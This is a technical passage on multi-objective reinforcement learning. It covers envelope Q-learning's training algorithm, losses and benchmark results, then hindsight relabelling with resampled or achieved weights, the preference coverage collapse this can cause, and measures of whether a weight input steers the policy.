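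### The training algorithm

The practical algorithm replaces the table with a network and the average over next states with recorded transitions. It runs as follows.

1. Start with an empty replay memory, a network **Q** and a loss setting λ = 0.
2. At the start of each episode, draw weights ω and keep them for the whole episode.
3. At each step, usually take the action with the highest ω·**Q**(s, a, ω). With probability ε, take a random action instead.
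4. Store the state, action, reward vector and next state. The stored transition doesn't include ω.
5. For each training update, draw a batch of stored transitions and a set W of fresh weights.
6. Pair every transition with every ωᵢ in W and compute a target **y**. If the episode ended there, **y** is just **r**. Otherwise **y** = **r** + γ**Q**(s′, a\*, ω\*), where a\* and ω\* maximise ωᵢ·**Q**(s′, a′, ω′) over all actions and all ω′ in W.
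7. Move the network's predictions towards the targets with a gradient step, then raise λ slightly.

The maximum in step 6 runs only over the sampled weights, since searching the whole simplex would be infeasible. The set W includes ωᵢ itself, so the update always considers every vector that the scalarised update would. The update can still miss a good vector if none of the sampled weights lead to it. In the earlier example, the correction for (0.8, 0.2) happens only if W also contains (0.2, 0.8) or other weights under which the network stores something close to (10, 0).

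In the fruit tree experiments, the replay memory holds 4,000 transitions and each batch contains 32. The algorithm draws transitions with a large utility error |ω·**y** − ω·**Q**| more often, a technique called prioritised replay. It keeps a second copy of the network, the target network, and refreshes it every 100 steps so that the targets don't shift with every gradient step.

### Two losses, and the order in which to use them

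Yang and colleagues measure the prediction error in two ways:

L^A = E[‖**y** − **Q**(s, a, ω)‖²]

L^B = E[|ω·**y** − ω·**Q**(s, a, ω)|]

L^A compares the full predicted and target vectors, while L^B compares only their utilities under ω. Suppose the target at equal weights is (7, 6) and the network predicts (13, 0). The squared error in L^A is 36 + 36 = 72, but the error in L^B is zero because both vectors have a utility of 6.5.

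Training minimises (1 − λ)L^A + λL^B, with λ rising from 0 to 1. This gradual change from one problem to another is called homotopy optimisation. Yang and colleagues argue that L^A is hard to minimise because the frontier's many separate solutions give the loss many local minima. L^B has fewer local minima but is too flat to train on alone, since many different vectors have the same utility. They start with L^A to bring the predictions near real returns, then shift to L^B to pull the predictions towards higher utility.

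One NeurIPS reviewer asked why the schedule runs in this direction. L^A is the standard loss for this kind of network, so one would expect training to finish on it. Demirel and colleagues describe envelope Q-learning with the schedule reversed, starting on L^B and ending on L^A. Their own extension uses the whole-vector loss throughout, plus a term that rewards predictions pointing in a similar direction to ω.

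The counterexample to Theorem 2 gives a reason to prefer finishing on L^A. L^B measures error in the same way as the distance d, so under ω = (1, 0) an estimate of (1, 5) has zero error when the target is (1, 0). This is harmless for the scalarised update, which uses the vectors stored under ω only through their dot product with ω. The envelope update also scores them with other weights, so the incorrect 5 can affect the result. If every update stays within ε of its exact target when scored with any weights, the final utilities are within ε/(1 − γ) of the best. A small L^B doesn't guarantee that the updates are this accurate, because it limits the error only along ω.

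The practical effect of this is uncertain. λ reaches 1 only at the end of training, and a network tends to give similar outputs for similar weights, so training at (0.9, 0.1) also limits its outputs at (1, 0). The published comparisons don't isolate the effect of the schedule's direction.

### How the extra maximum can spread errors

Taking a maximum over noisy estimates gives a value that is too high on average, because the maximum tends to be an estimate with a positive error. Ordinary Q-learning already has this problem when it takes the maximum over actions. The envelope update takes the maximum over both actions and sampled weights, so with two actions and 32 sets of weights it has 64 candidates instead of two. If all the candidates had the same true value and independent errors, the highest of 64 would exceed that value by about 2.3 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.56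 for the higher of two. The real increase should be smaller, because estimates from the same network tend to have similar errors and many candidates are clearly worse than the best.

The envelope update can also carry an error from one set of weights to another. Suppose the network stores B's return under w = 0.6 as (7, 9) instead of (7, 6). At w = 0.2 the correct choice is C, which is worth 8. The inflated vector is worth 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.6, so the envelope update for w = 0.2 chooses it over C. The scalarised update for w = 0.2 would not consider that vector, because it uses only the returns stored under w = 0.2.

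Yang and colleagues use double Q-learning to reduce overestimation. In the version that Demirel and colleagues describe, the current network chooses a\* and ω\*, and the target network, an older copy, supplies the vector. An overestimate in the current network may still affect which a\* and ω\* are chosen, but the error enters the target only to the extent that the target network shares it.

Random environments make the estimates noisier. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, point out that with linear weights, if an error of size ε makes the agent prefer the wrong action, that choice lowers utility by at most ε. With a non-linear utility, the loss can be far larger. In their example, the user requires a minimum on one objective, and an error of 0.5 makes an action worth −94 appear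 to be worth 6, so the agent prefers it to one worth 5. Their experiments use a different algorithm with non-linear utilities, so they don't show how well the envelope update works in random environments. The limit of ε also applies only to a single choice, and errors in training targets can accumulate over many updates.

### Measuring coverage and adaptation

Yang and colleagues use two main measures. The coverage ratio tells us how completely the agent has found the convex coverage set. Precision is the share of the agent's outcomes that belong to the set, within a tolerance, and recall is the share of the set that the agent has found. The coverage ratio is their harmonic mean:

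CR = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The adaptation error measures how far the agent's utility falls below the best possible utility when the agent is given the weights ω. This gap is divided by the best possible utility and averaged over randomly drawn ω.

For example, an agent that finds B and C but misses A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its coverage ratio is 0.8. Its adaptation error is zero for w up to 2/3, where B or C is best. Above that, it chooses B and loses a share (9w − 6)/(10w) of the best utility. The average loss over uniformly drawn weights is about 5.7%. Missing a third of the outcomes reduces utility only slightly on average because B is a fair substitute for A over much of the range where A is best.

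Dividing by the best utility turns even a small loss into a huge relative error when that utility is close to zero. This can happen in the treasure-hunting task below, where the best utility is negative if only time matters and positive if only treasure matters, so it crosses zero at some weighting in between. Adaptation errors in that task therefore can't be read as ordinary percentages.

### The four test domains

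Deep Sea Treasure is a standard benchmark in which a submarine moves through a 10-by-11 grid containing ten treasures. Treasures further from the start are worth more. Each move gives a reward of -1 on the time objective, and reaching a treasure gives a reward equal to its value on the treasure objective. Yang and colleagues chose the values so that each of the ten outcomes is best for some set of linear weights.

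**Fruit Tree Navigation** uses the binary tree with six objectives. The agent starts at the root and goes left or right until it reaches a leaf, where it receives amounts of protein, carbohydrates, fats, vitamins, minerals and water. All other rewards are zero. A tree of depth d has 2^d leaves, and each leaf is the best choice for some weights.

In **Dialog**, the restaurant hotline, a simulated user can ask for nine kinds of information about 110 database entries. A 15% error rate simulates mistakes in speech recognition and understanding. The agents train on 3,000 dialogues.

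SuperMario is the first stage of Super Mario Bros., with separate rewards for moving forward, saving time, staying alive, collecting coins and eliminating enemies. The agent trains for 32,000 episodes.

The best possible returns in Dialog and SuperMario are unknown, so Yang and colleagues report the average utility over randomly drawn weights instead.

### The 2019 results

The main comparison includes three other methods. MOFQI is the linear version of Castelletti and colleagues' fitted Q-iteration. CN+OLS trains a conditioned network at corner weights chosen by optimistic linear support. The third method is the network with the scalarised update. Yang and colleagues describe the figures as means and standard deviations over five training runs.

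| Measure | MOFQI | CN+OLS | Scalarised | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure, coverage ratio | 0.639 ± 0.421 | 0.751 ± 0.163 | 0.989 ± 0.024 | 0.994 ± 0.001 |
| Treasure, adaptation error | 139.6 ± 26.0 | 34.6 ± 1.4 | 0.165 ± 0.096 | 0.152 ± 0.006 |
| Fruit tree (depth 6), coverage ratio | 0.197 ± 0.000 | – | 0.914 ± 0.044 | 0.987 ± 0.021 |
| Fruit tree (depth 6), adaptation error | 0.176 ± 0.001 | – | 0.016 ± 0.005 | 0.006 ± 0.001 |
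| Dialog, average utility | 2.17 ± 0.21 | 2.53 ± 0.22 | 2.38 ± 0.22 | 2.65 ± 0.22 |
| SuperMario, average utility | – | – | 162.7 ± 77.7 | 321.2 ± 146.9 |

The envelope method has the best average on every measure. Its lead over the scalarised method is negligible in Deep Sea Treasure, as one might expect with only ten outcomes to find. The difference is clearer in the fruit tree and depends on the tree's depth. The next table uses the results with 32 sampled weights per update. Its leaf counts are estimated from the coverage ratios, and its adaptation errors are converted from a related score that Yang and colleagues report.

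| Depth | Leaves | Coverage ratio, scalarised / envelope | Leaves found | Adaptation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.997 / 1.000 | 32 / 32 | 1.0% / 1.0% |
| 6 | 64 | 0.914 / 0.987 | 54 / 62 | 1.6% / 0.6% |
| 7 | 128 | 0.683 / 0.800 | 66 / 85 | 7.7% / 2.7% |

At depth 7, even the envelope method misses about a third of the leaves. This may be partly because every agent trained for 5,000 episodes regardless of depth, which is about 156 episodes per leaf at depth 5 but only 39 at depth 7.

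These results don't show that the extra maximum causes the improvement. If W contains only one set of weights, the envelope update has no others to search, so it makes the same choice as the scalarised update. Yet at depth 6, with one set of weights per update, the envelope method's coverage ratio is 0.924 and the scalarised method's is 0.625. Something else must account for that difference, and a likely candidate is the scalar outputs that the supplement describes for the baseline.

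In the Dialog results, adapting to the user gained little over the best fixed policy tested. That policy, a single-objective agent trained with fixed weights of 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on success, has an average utility of 2.53, compared with 2.65 for the envelope method and 2.38 for the scalarised method. The envelope method succeeds in 89.5% of dialogues and the scalarised method in 86.4%, and both take 8.08 turns on average. The margins of error are doubtful, because those for the success rates match a 95% confidence interval for 5,000 test dialogues and so seem to reflect variation between dialogues rather than between training runs.

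In SuperMario, the envelope method has about twice the average utility of the scalarised method, but the runs vary widely. Yang and colleagues report p < 0.05, but a two-sided test on their printed means and deviations, with five runs per method, gives about 0.07, so they probably used a one-sided test. The advantage also depends on the weights. The envelope method averages 601 against the scalarised method's 317 when the weight is split equally between moving forward and time, and 320 against 302 when all five objectives are weighted equally.

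Yang and colleagues also tested how well the networks predict their own utilities, using a score where 1 is perfect. In Deep Sea Treasure, the scalarised network scored 0.950 and the envelope network 0.850. In the fruit tree of depth 6, with 32 sampled weights, the envelope network scored 0.851 and the scalarised network 0.799. The score doesn't measure the direction of the errors, so it can't confirm that the envelope network overestimates. The results do show that a network can choose well and still predict its returns less accurately, which matters when the predicted vectors are used to infer hidden weights.

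### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Demirel and colleagues compare their distributed extension, D-EQL, with envelope Q-learning on the same treasure and fruit tree tasks. On the depth-7 fruit tree, they report a coverage ratio of 1.0 for D-EQL and 0.819 for the original method. All their coverage figures for the original method match those from 2019, so they appear to have copied them rather than run the method again. D-EQL also trained for far longer, up to a million steps, whereas the original method's 5,000 episodes at depth 7 amount to 35,000. The result shows that a method using the envelope update can find all 128 outcomes, but not how much of the improvement comes from the new design.

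In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) tested an algorithm they call Envelope with five random seeds on three tasks. In species conservation, the agent manages two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat. In resource gathering, it collects gold, gems and stones that reappear at random places on a grid. In web advertising, it chooses which of seven products to advertise to visitors, whose behaviour is highly random.

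They compared it with GPI-LS, which uses generalised policy improvement and selects its training weights, and with PCN, which takes a desired return as input instead of weights. They scored the methods by hypervolume, the size of the region of returns that the agent's policies dominate, measured from a fixed worst point. A higher hypervolume is better.

| Task | PCN | GPI-LS | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
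| Species conservation (×10⁴) | 1.81 ± 0.14 | 2.82 ± 0.03 | 2.35 ± 0.18 |
| Resource gathering (×10⁵) | 11.69 ± 0.90 | 7.33 ± 0.19 | 17.51 ± 3.73 |
| Web advertising (×10⁹) | 10.17 ± 0.22 | 10.44 ± 0.86 | 10.55 ± 1.96 |

Envelope is clearly ahead in resource gathering and behind GPI-LS in species conservation. In web advertising, the differences are well within the margins of error. The method is therefore still competitive with later ones in random environments, though not consistently better.

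It is less clear which update produced these figures. The Bellman equation Siddique and colleagues give for Envelope takes the maximum over actions only, which is the scalarised update. Their code may differ from the equation, and they include no scalarised baseline that would settle the question. No independent benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare the two updates with everything else equal.

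## Reusing experience under other weights

The envelope algorithm draws new weights each time it trains on a transition, rather than storing the weights the agent was following when it collected that transition. Yang and colleagues adapted this from hindsight experience replay, a technique for training agents to reach many different goals. Some later methods cite the same technique but choose the new weights differently, which can make the agent perform much worse.

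### Hindsight replay with goals

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks in which the agent gets a reward only when it succeeds. Suppose a robot arm must push a block to a target, and each step scores 0 if the block is at the target and −1 otherwise. An untrained arm almost never gets the block to the target, so nearly all its episodes score −1 throughout and give it nothing to learn from. But if the agent stores an episode a second time, with the block's final position as the goal, it has an example of success.

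The final position is one choice of replacement goal. *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (2021) lists three others: a later state from the same episode, any state from the same episode, and any state the agent has visited so far. Replacement goals are easy at first, since even an arm moving at random reaches them, and get harder as the arm improves. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum.

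Swapping goals is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do, as *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. The recorded motion is therefore equally good evidence for any goal. The agent must be able to compute the reward for the new goal, and it needs an off-policy learning algorithm, which can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. A state that the agent has reached makes an especially useful goal, because success means being close to the goal, wherever it is.

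Weights also affect only the choice of actions, so the agent can replay a transition under any weights. But an agent doesn't reach a set of weights the way it reaches a goal, so it is less obvious which ones to use. Yang and colleagues draw them at random, regardless of what happened in the episode, and we can call these resampled weights. Other methods use achieved weights, which they calculate from the balance of returns in the episode.

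### Resampled weights

Once the agent has acted, the reward vector and the next state do not depend on the weights. Only the training target does, and the algorithm recomputes it each time.

Suppose a transition has reward (1, 0), and in the next state the network estimates a return of (7, 6) for one action and (0, 10) for another. Let γ = 0.9. At w = 0.5, the first action has the higher weighted return, 6.5 against 5, so the target is (1, 0) + 0.9 × (7, 6) = (7.3, 5.4). At w = 0.2, the second action has the higher weighted return, 8 against 6.2, so the target is (1, 9). The same transition therefore gives a correct target for each weight.

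Reusing experience under other weights requires vector rewards, since a scalar reward at w = 0.5 doesn't determine the reward at w = 0.2. Resampling the weights is therefore possible in the learning phase but not in the adaptation phase, where the agent receives only scalar rewards.

PD-MORL also draws its replacement weights independently of the episode, as does the distributed version of envelope Q-learning by Demirel and colleagues. Demirel and colleagues report that the original algorithm's prioritised replay sets each transition's priority once and never updates it, even though the size of the transition's error depends on the weights. Their version updates the priorities during training.

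Yang and colleagues tested how much resampling helps by varying N, the number of weight vectors per transition, on the depth-6 fruit tree. The adaptation errors are again converted from their related score.

| N | Coverage ratio, scalarised | Coverage ratio, envelope | Adaptation error, scalarised | Adaptation error, envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.924 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 0.765 | 0.986 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
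| 8 | 0.856 | 0.981 | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 0.898 | 0.995 | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 32 | 0.914 | 0.987 | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 64 | 0.945 | 0.990 | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 128 | 0.926 | 0.995 | 1.5% | 0.5% |

As N rises from 1 to 128, the scalarised method goes from about 29 to 55 of the tree's 64 leaves, and the envelope method from about 55 to 63. Most of the envelope method's improvement comes by N = 4.

The scalarised figures are the better evidence for resampling, because in that method N changes only how many weights each transition trains under. In the envelope method, a larger N also gives the update more candidates to search for the best stored vector, so its figures combine the two effects. Neither column shows what happens without resampling, because the algorithm draws fresh weights even at N = 1. The closest comparison is the mining-cart experiment of Abels and colleagues, where training on earlier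 weights as well as the current ones lowered the final regret.

Yang and colleagues say that training is fast at N = 1 and slow at N = 128, but give no timings. With 32 transitions per batch, raising N from 1 to 128 increases the number of transition-weight pairs per update from 32 to 4,096, and the number of network evaluations grows in proportion. The envelope update also compares every pair with 2N candidates (two actions under each of the N weights), so the number of comparisons grows with N², from 64 to about a million. Each comparison is only a weighted sum of six numbers, so the network evaluations may still take most of the time.

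Yang and colleagues also argued that the envelope method is more sample-efficient because it reaches a given adaptation error with a smaller N. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that a larger N doesn't require more interaction with the environment. The reviewer was right, because a smaller N saves computation but not data. A better argument for sample efficiency is that the envelope method has higher coverage at the same N after the same 5,000 episodes, although the difference in network outputs may explain part of this advantage.

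Resampling weights can't reveal the fruit at a leaf the agent has never reached. On the tree of depth 7, the envelope method's coverage rises from 0.60 at N = 1 to 0.794 at N = 16, but only to 0.820 at N = 128. The replay memory may add to the problem. At this depth it holds only about 570 episodes, so the agent can forget a leaf it rarely visits.

### Achieved weights

Suppose an agent asked to act for w = 0.8 ends an episode with a return of (3, 9). The achieved weights are proportional to that return, which gives w = 3/12 = 0.25. The agent then trains on the episode as if someone had asked for 0.25. This treats the episode like one that missed its intended goal but reached a different one.

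The analogy is weak, because a return's proportions needn't match the weights for which that return is best. They happen to match in the three-policy example, where policy B returns (7, 6) and its achieved weight, 7/13 = 0.54, lies in B's optimality region. But in the version with smaller units for the second objective, B returns (7, 600) and its achieved weight drops to 0.01, although B is best only for w between 0.983 and 0.995. Using larger numbers for an objective raises the achieved weight on that objective but lowers the weight at which a given compromise is best.

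Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025), in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report gains from a method that includes achieved weights. They added it to CAPQL, which otherwise trains on each transition only under the weights the agent was following at the time. Their method, HPR, keeps that original transition and adds two kinds of copies:

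- **Neighbours.** HPR draws up to four new weight vectors from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over the weight simplex) centred on the original weights. A setting κ controls how close they are. With two objectives and original weights of 0.5 each, the standard deviation is about 0.15 at κ = 10 and 0.07 at κ = 50.
- **Achieved weights.** When the episode ends, HPR adds one more copy of each transition, with weights based on the episode's discounted return. It first passes each component through the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), to make it positive.

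Optional filters reject a copy if its weights fit the episode's return poorly.

Shianifar and colleagues trained both versions for 300,000 steps on six simulated robots with two objectives each, using five random seeds. They measured hypervolume and expected utility, which is the agent's average utility over a distribution of weights when it acts on the weights it is given. Yang and colleagues call this "average utility". In the three-policy example with uniformly drawn weights, a perfect agent has an expected utility of 7.73, and an agent that always plays B has 6.5.

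| Robot | Expected utility, CAPQL | Expected utility, with HPR | Hypervolume (millions), CAPQL | Hypervolume (millions), with HPR | p-value for hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,371 ± 635 | 2,943 ± 144 | 4.75 | 7.20 | 0.075 |
| Walker | 1,056 ± 273 | 1,321 ± 208 | 1.33 | 2.99 | 0.008 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,617 ± 202 | 1,603 ± 320 | 8.72 | 5.99 | 0.035 |
| Humanoid | 323 ± 125 | 1,613 ± 464 | 0.52 | 9.63 | 0.0009 |
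| Ant | 1,823 ± 191 | 2,061 ± 157 | 3.23 | 4.54 | 0.006 |
| Swimmer | 22.2 ± 1.7 | 22.1 ± 1.9 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.29 |

HPR significantly increased hypervolume on three robots and reduced it on the half-cheetah. The evidence on expected utility is weaker. Shianifar and colleagues tested only hypervolume for significance, and applying the same kind of test to the printed means and deviations shows a significant gain in expected utility only for the humanoid.

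It isn't clear which part of HPR produced the gains. Shianifar and colleagues tried several numbers of neighbours, values of κ and proportions of relabelled data, but they don't say which settings produced each result, and they didn't test neighbours and achieved weights separately. The softplus step also causes a problem on four of the six robots, where one objective is an energy cost. The return for that objective is negative, and softplus turns a clearly negative number into almost zero. For example, a return of (300, −5) gives the cost a weight of about 0.00002. Two of those four robots, the walker and the humanoid, improved anyway, so their gains more likely came from the neighbours.

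### Damage in 19 of 36 settings

Bonin, Strickland and Durand tested achieved weights much more widely in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They ran four algorithms on nine control tasks with two or three objectives, for a total of 36 settings. The algorithms were CAPQL, GPI-PD, and two hybrids that separate the effect of the learning rule from the effect of how each method draws its training weights. Most comparisons used 16 random seeds and 150,000 training steps.

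The usual formula for achieved weights is flawed because it sets negative returns to zero before scaling the result to sum to one. An energy cost is always negative, so it always gets zero weight, however little energy the agent used. On four tasks with such a cost, 86 to 100% of the relabelled weights either put everything on one objective or weighted all objectives equally.

Bonin and colleagues corrected this by rescaling each objective so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. If speed ranges from 0 to 4 and the energy reward from −1 to 0, an outcome of (3, −0.5) becomes (0.75, 0.5). This gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0.

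They measured the effect of relabelling on expected utility with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the pooled standard deviation. With CAPQL, correcting the formula changed the effect on the two-objective ant from −1.41 to +0.04, so the faulty formula had caused all the harm there. The effect on the half-cheetah shrank from −1.80 to −0.63. But on the two-objective hopper, where the fault rarely occurs, relabelling was severely harmful under both formulas.

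The main results all use the corrected formula. Relabelling worsened performance in 19 of the 36 settings, had no clear effect in 16 and improved it in one. The worst case was GPI-PD on the half-cheetah, with d = −4.03. The one improvement was GPI-PD on the three-objective ant, where expected utility rose from 108 to 124. Three of the four algorithms did worse with relabelling in five settings each, and the fourth did worse in four. All four did worse on the three-objective hopper.

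### How coverage collapses

Bonin and colleagues propose a mechanism they call preference coverage collapse. For example, a hopping robot that falls over after a few dozen steps moves only a short way forward, whatever weights it was following, so its achieved weights are about the same every time. If those achieved weights replace the ones it was following, the network trains repeatedly on one small part of the simplex and gets little practice elsewhere.

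Each relabelled transition is still a sound training example, for the same reason as under resampled weights. The problem is that almost all of them concern the same few weights. The training errors fit this explanation. In 34 of the 36 settings, the network's error was smaller under the achieved weights than under the original ones, so noisy targets did not cause the problem. Calculating the achieved weights from the rest of the episode instead of a single step made them less noisy, but recovered only 7% of the loss on the two-objective hopper.

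Ending an episode after a fall makes the harm from relabelling worse but isn't necessary for it. When Bonin and colleagues let the hopper's episodes continue after a fall, the effect of relabelling shrank from −2.86 to −0.51. The swimmer and half-cheetah never end an episode early, yet they were among the most harmed.

They measured the collapse by abandoned preference mass, the share of all weights for which the agent's best available utility is less than 90% of the baseline's. For example, an agent with only policy B left gets less than 90% of a perfect agent's utility when w is below 0.3 or above 0.75, so its abandoned preference mass is 55%.

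In the harmed settings, relabelling abandoned 69% of the weights on average. Across the 32 settings where Bonin and colleagues could calculate this share, it was higher where the harm was greater (a rank correlation of −0.73). Some correlation is inevitable because they calculate abandoned mass and expected utility from the same sets of returns, and they acknowledge that the measure describes the harm but doesn't independently explain it. Utility at individual weights gives more direct evidence. In three of the four harmed settings with the clearest results, utility held up near the achieved weights and fell steeply elsewhere.

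Counting the different trade-offs the agent offers was less informative. After relabelling, the CAPQL agent on the two-objective hopper still offered a variety of trade-offs, but all of them were poor, and its abandoned mass was 100%.

The most useful result for practice concerns the share of transitions that receive achieved weights. On the two-objective hopper with CAPQL, the effects were:

| Share relabelled | Effect on expected utility (d) |
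|---|---|
| 25% | +0.15 |
| 50% | +0.02 |
| 75% | −0.49 |
| 100% | −3.48 |

In Bonin and colleagues' test, the agent needed only a minority of transitions with their original weights to maintain its coverage. They tested one algorithm on a single task, so the threshold may differ elsewhere.

### Mixing the two sets of weights

Their repair is to relabel each transition with a mixture:

ω_used = 0.75 × ω_original + 0.25 × ω_achieved

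If the agent was following w = 0.8 and its achieved weight was 0.25, it trains on a mixture of the two, 0.66. Because the original weights vary between episodes, the mixtures vary too, even if the achieved weights are always the same.

With the 0.25 fixed in advance, mixing recovered 16 of the 19 harmed settings and reduced the abandoned mass from 69% to 6%. The other three had been harmed only mildly, so their recovery was hard to measure. The ant that had benefited from relabelling improved further, with d rising from 1.03 to 2.42. Mixing harmed one of the 16 settings where relabelling had no clear effect, GPI-PD on a task in which a car must climb a hill. Bonin and colleagues also tried rejecting relabelled transitions with large errors, but this recovered only 62% of the loss on the half-cheetah and swimmer, as expected if noise wasn't the cause.

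But mixing mostly just restores what the agent would have achieved without relabelling. It also narrows the range of training weights. If every episode achieved 0.25, the mixtures would run from about 0.06 to 0.81, and the network would never train on weights above that. This could matter when the hidden weights are at a corner of the simplex, as they are in Yang and colleagues' tests.

Bonin and colleagues limit their claims to the kind of tasks and algorithms they tested. They did not test discrete actions or more than three objectives, so their evidence does not cover the envelope method on the six-objective fruit tree task. They also note that their corrected formula fixes one fault and may leave others. Dependence on units is probably one of the remaining faults, since the result still depends on each objective's observed range.

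### Why the two studies disagree

Unlike the relabelling that Bonin and colleagues tested, HPR always keeps a copy of each transition with its original weights. If every copy is equally likely to enter a training batch, copies with achieved weights make up half the data with no neighbours, a third with one and a sixth with four. The results on the hopper suggest that none of these shares would do much harm.

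Bonin and colleagues also describe storing the relabelled copy alongside the original. However, their worst result on the hopper came when they relabelled 100% of transitions, and they attribute the failure to near-total replacement. Their main results therefore seem to come from replacing the original weights, which HPR doesn't do.

This explains why HPR might be harmless but not why it helps. The neighbours may help by extending training beyond the cone from which CAPQL draws its weights. But Bonin and colleagues also replaced CAPQL's weights with uniformly drawn ones, which should widen the range even more, and found no clear effect on the two-objective hopper (d = −0.15) or the swimmer (+0.12). Training time may also matter, since HPR's large gain on the humanoid appeared late in a run twice as long as Bonin and colleagues'. Testing neighbours, achieved weights and original copies separately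 in the same code would settle the question, but nobody seems to have done so.

### Relabelling by inverse reinforcement learning

*Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* offers a more principled way to find weights that suit an episode. It uses ideas from inverse reinforcement learning to choose the task that best explains what the agent did. For linear weights, this means looking for weights under which the episode's return compares well with the alternatives, instead of copying the return's proportions. Eysenbach and colleagues proposed a related method in the same year.

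For example, policy D returns (3, 8), so its achieved weight is 3/11 = 0.27. At that weight, D falls 0.64 short of the best policy. Its smallest shortfall at any weight is 0.18, at w = 0.36, so inverse reinforcement learning would choose about 0.36. Inverse reinforcement learning also handles the change of units correctly, because it would choose a weight at which B is the best policy.

The comparison requires a good set of alternative returns, which the agent lacks early in training. If the agent's behaviour hardly varies, the chosen weights will hardly vary either, so coverage could still collapse. Neither Bonin and colleagues nor Shianifar and colleagues tested this kind of relabelling.

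### A default, and a sign of damage

For the envelope method, the best-supported choice is to resample weights from the same distribution the agent uses when collecting experience. In the fruit tree environment, 16 to 32 weight vectors per transition give most of the benefit. For continuous-control methods such as CAPQL, training on the original weights is a reasonable starting point, since resampling had no clear effect in the two available tests. Anyone adding achieved weights should correct for negative and differently scaled objectives, and either keep the original weights on at least half of the training data or mix at 0.25.

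The clearest sign that relabelling has damaged an agent is an uneven loss of utility. Training a second agent without relabelling and comparing the two on an evenly spaced grid of weights will show this. If the relabelled agent keeps up near the trade-off it usually achieves but falls more than 10% behind over much of the rest of the grid, relabelling has probably narrowed its coverage, and a later search over the weight input can't find behaviour that the network has lost. A histogram of the weights in the training batches takes less compute and gives an earlier warning, in the form of a cluster around one point or at a corner. A low training error doesn't rule out damage, because in Bonin and colleagues' experiments the damaged networks fitted their narrow range of weights best.

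## Checking that the weight input steers the policy

If the network ignores its weight input, a search over that input can't identify the true weights. If the network responds in the wrong direction, the best-scoring input will be far from the true weights. Both faults are easy to detect before the search, while the agent still receives a separate reward for each objective. However, the usual measures of a multi-objective agent can miss them.

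### What the usual measures miss

Consider four imaginary agents in the three-policy example.

- The perfect agent plays whichever of A, B and C is best for its weight input.
- The fixed agent always plays B.
- The reversed agent treats an input of w as 1 − w, so it plays A when the first objective has a low weight and C when it has a high one.
- The blending agent plays A with probability w and C otherwise. Its average return is (10w, 10 − 10w), and it never plays B.

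The most commonly reported measure is hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area that the agent's returns dominate, measured from a chosen reference point. With a reference point of (−1, −1), B alone covers 8 × 7 = 56, and adding A and C increases this only to 63, so the fixed agent gets 89% of the perfect agent's hypervolume. With a reference point of (0, 0), A and C add nothing, and both agents score 42. De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that hypervolume favours returns in the middle of the frontier and depends heavily on the reference point.

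Sparsity measures the gaps between an agent's returns. For each objective d, we sort the n returns and square the differences between neighbours:

SP = 1/(n − 1) × Σ_d Σ_i (vᵢ₊₁ᵈ − vᵢᵈ)²

Lower sparsity means a finer choice of trade-offs, so researchers usually treat it as better. The perfect agent's sparsity is (49 + 9 + 36 + 16)/2 = 55. The fixed agent has one return and no gaps, so its sparsity is 0 by convention, the best possible value.

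Ambadkar and colleagues found a sparsity of 0 for several earlier methods on a simulated humanoid and concluded that these methods had collapsed to a single policy. The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the table gives sparsity in units of 10,000 and rounds the earlier methods to two decimals. D3PO's own value of 0.003 would also appear as 0 with that rounding. Their plots of the returns are more convincing because they show only one or two points on the frontier for some of the earlier methods.

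Expected utility takes the weights into account, but its common form uses the best return in the agent's whole set for each weight, rather than the return the policy produces when given that weight. The reversed agent has the same set of returns as the perfect agent, so both have an expected utility of 7.73, but the reversed agent delivers only 3.18.

The version of expected utility defined earlier avoids this problem because it counts only the policy's own return at each weight. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* uses this version too, but it also describes the measure as a function of the saved set of returns, so it is worth checking which version a piece of code computes.

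The table compares the four agents. The first two measures use inputs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the others use uniformly drawn weights.

| Agent | Hypervolume | Sparsity | Expected utility, best of set | Expected utility, delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 63 | 55 | 7.73 | 7.73 |
| Fixed | 56 | 0 | 6.50 | 6.50 |
| Reversed | 63 | 55 | 7.73 | 3.18 |
| Blending | 66 | 2 | 7.50 | 6.67 |

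The perfect agent delivers the most utility, but the blending agent has better hypervolume and sparsity. The blending agent delivers almost the same utility as the fixed agent, even though only the blending agent responds to changes in the input, and it responds to all of them.

### Controllability

De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose measuring the response directly. They define the controllability of objective d as

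COᵈ = E_w[fᵈ(w, v_w)],

where v_w is the vector return the agent achieves with weight input w, and fᵈ is a function that scores how well the two match on objective d. They want returns to depend on the weights in a predictable way, and different weights to produce measurably different returns.

The test for linear weights is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between the weight on an objective and the return on it. We run the agent with a set of weight vectors and record its return on each objective. For each objective, we rank the runs by weight and by return, and calculate the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. A value of 1 means a higher weight always brings a higher return, and −1 means it always brings a lower one.

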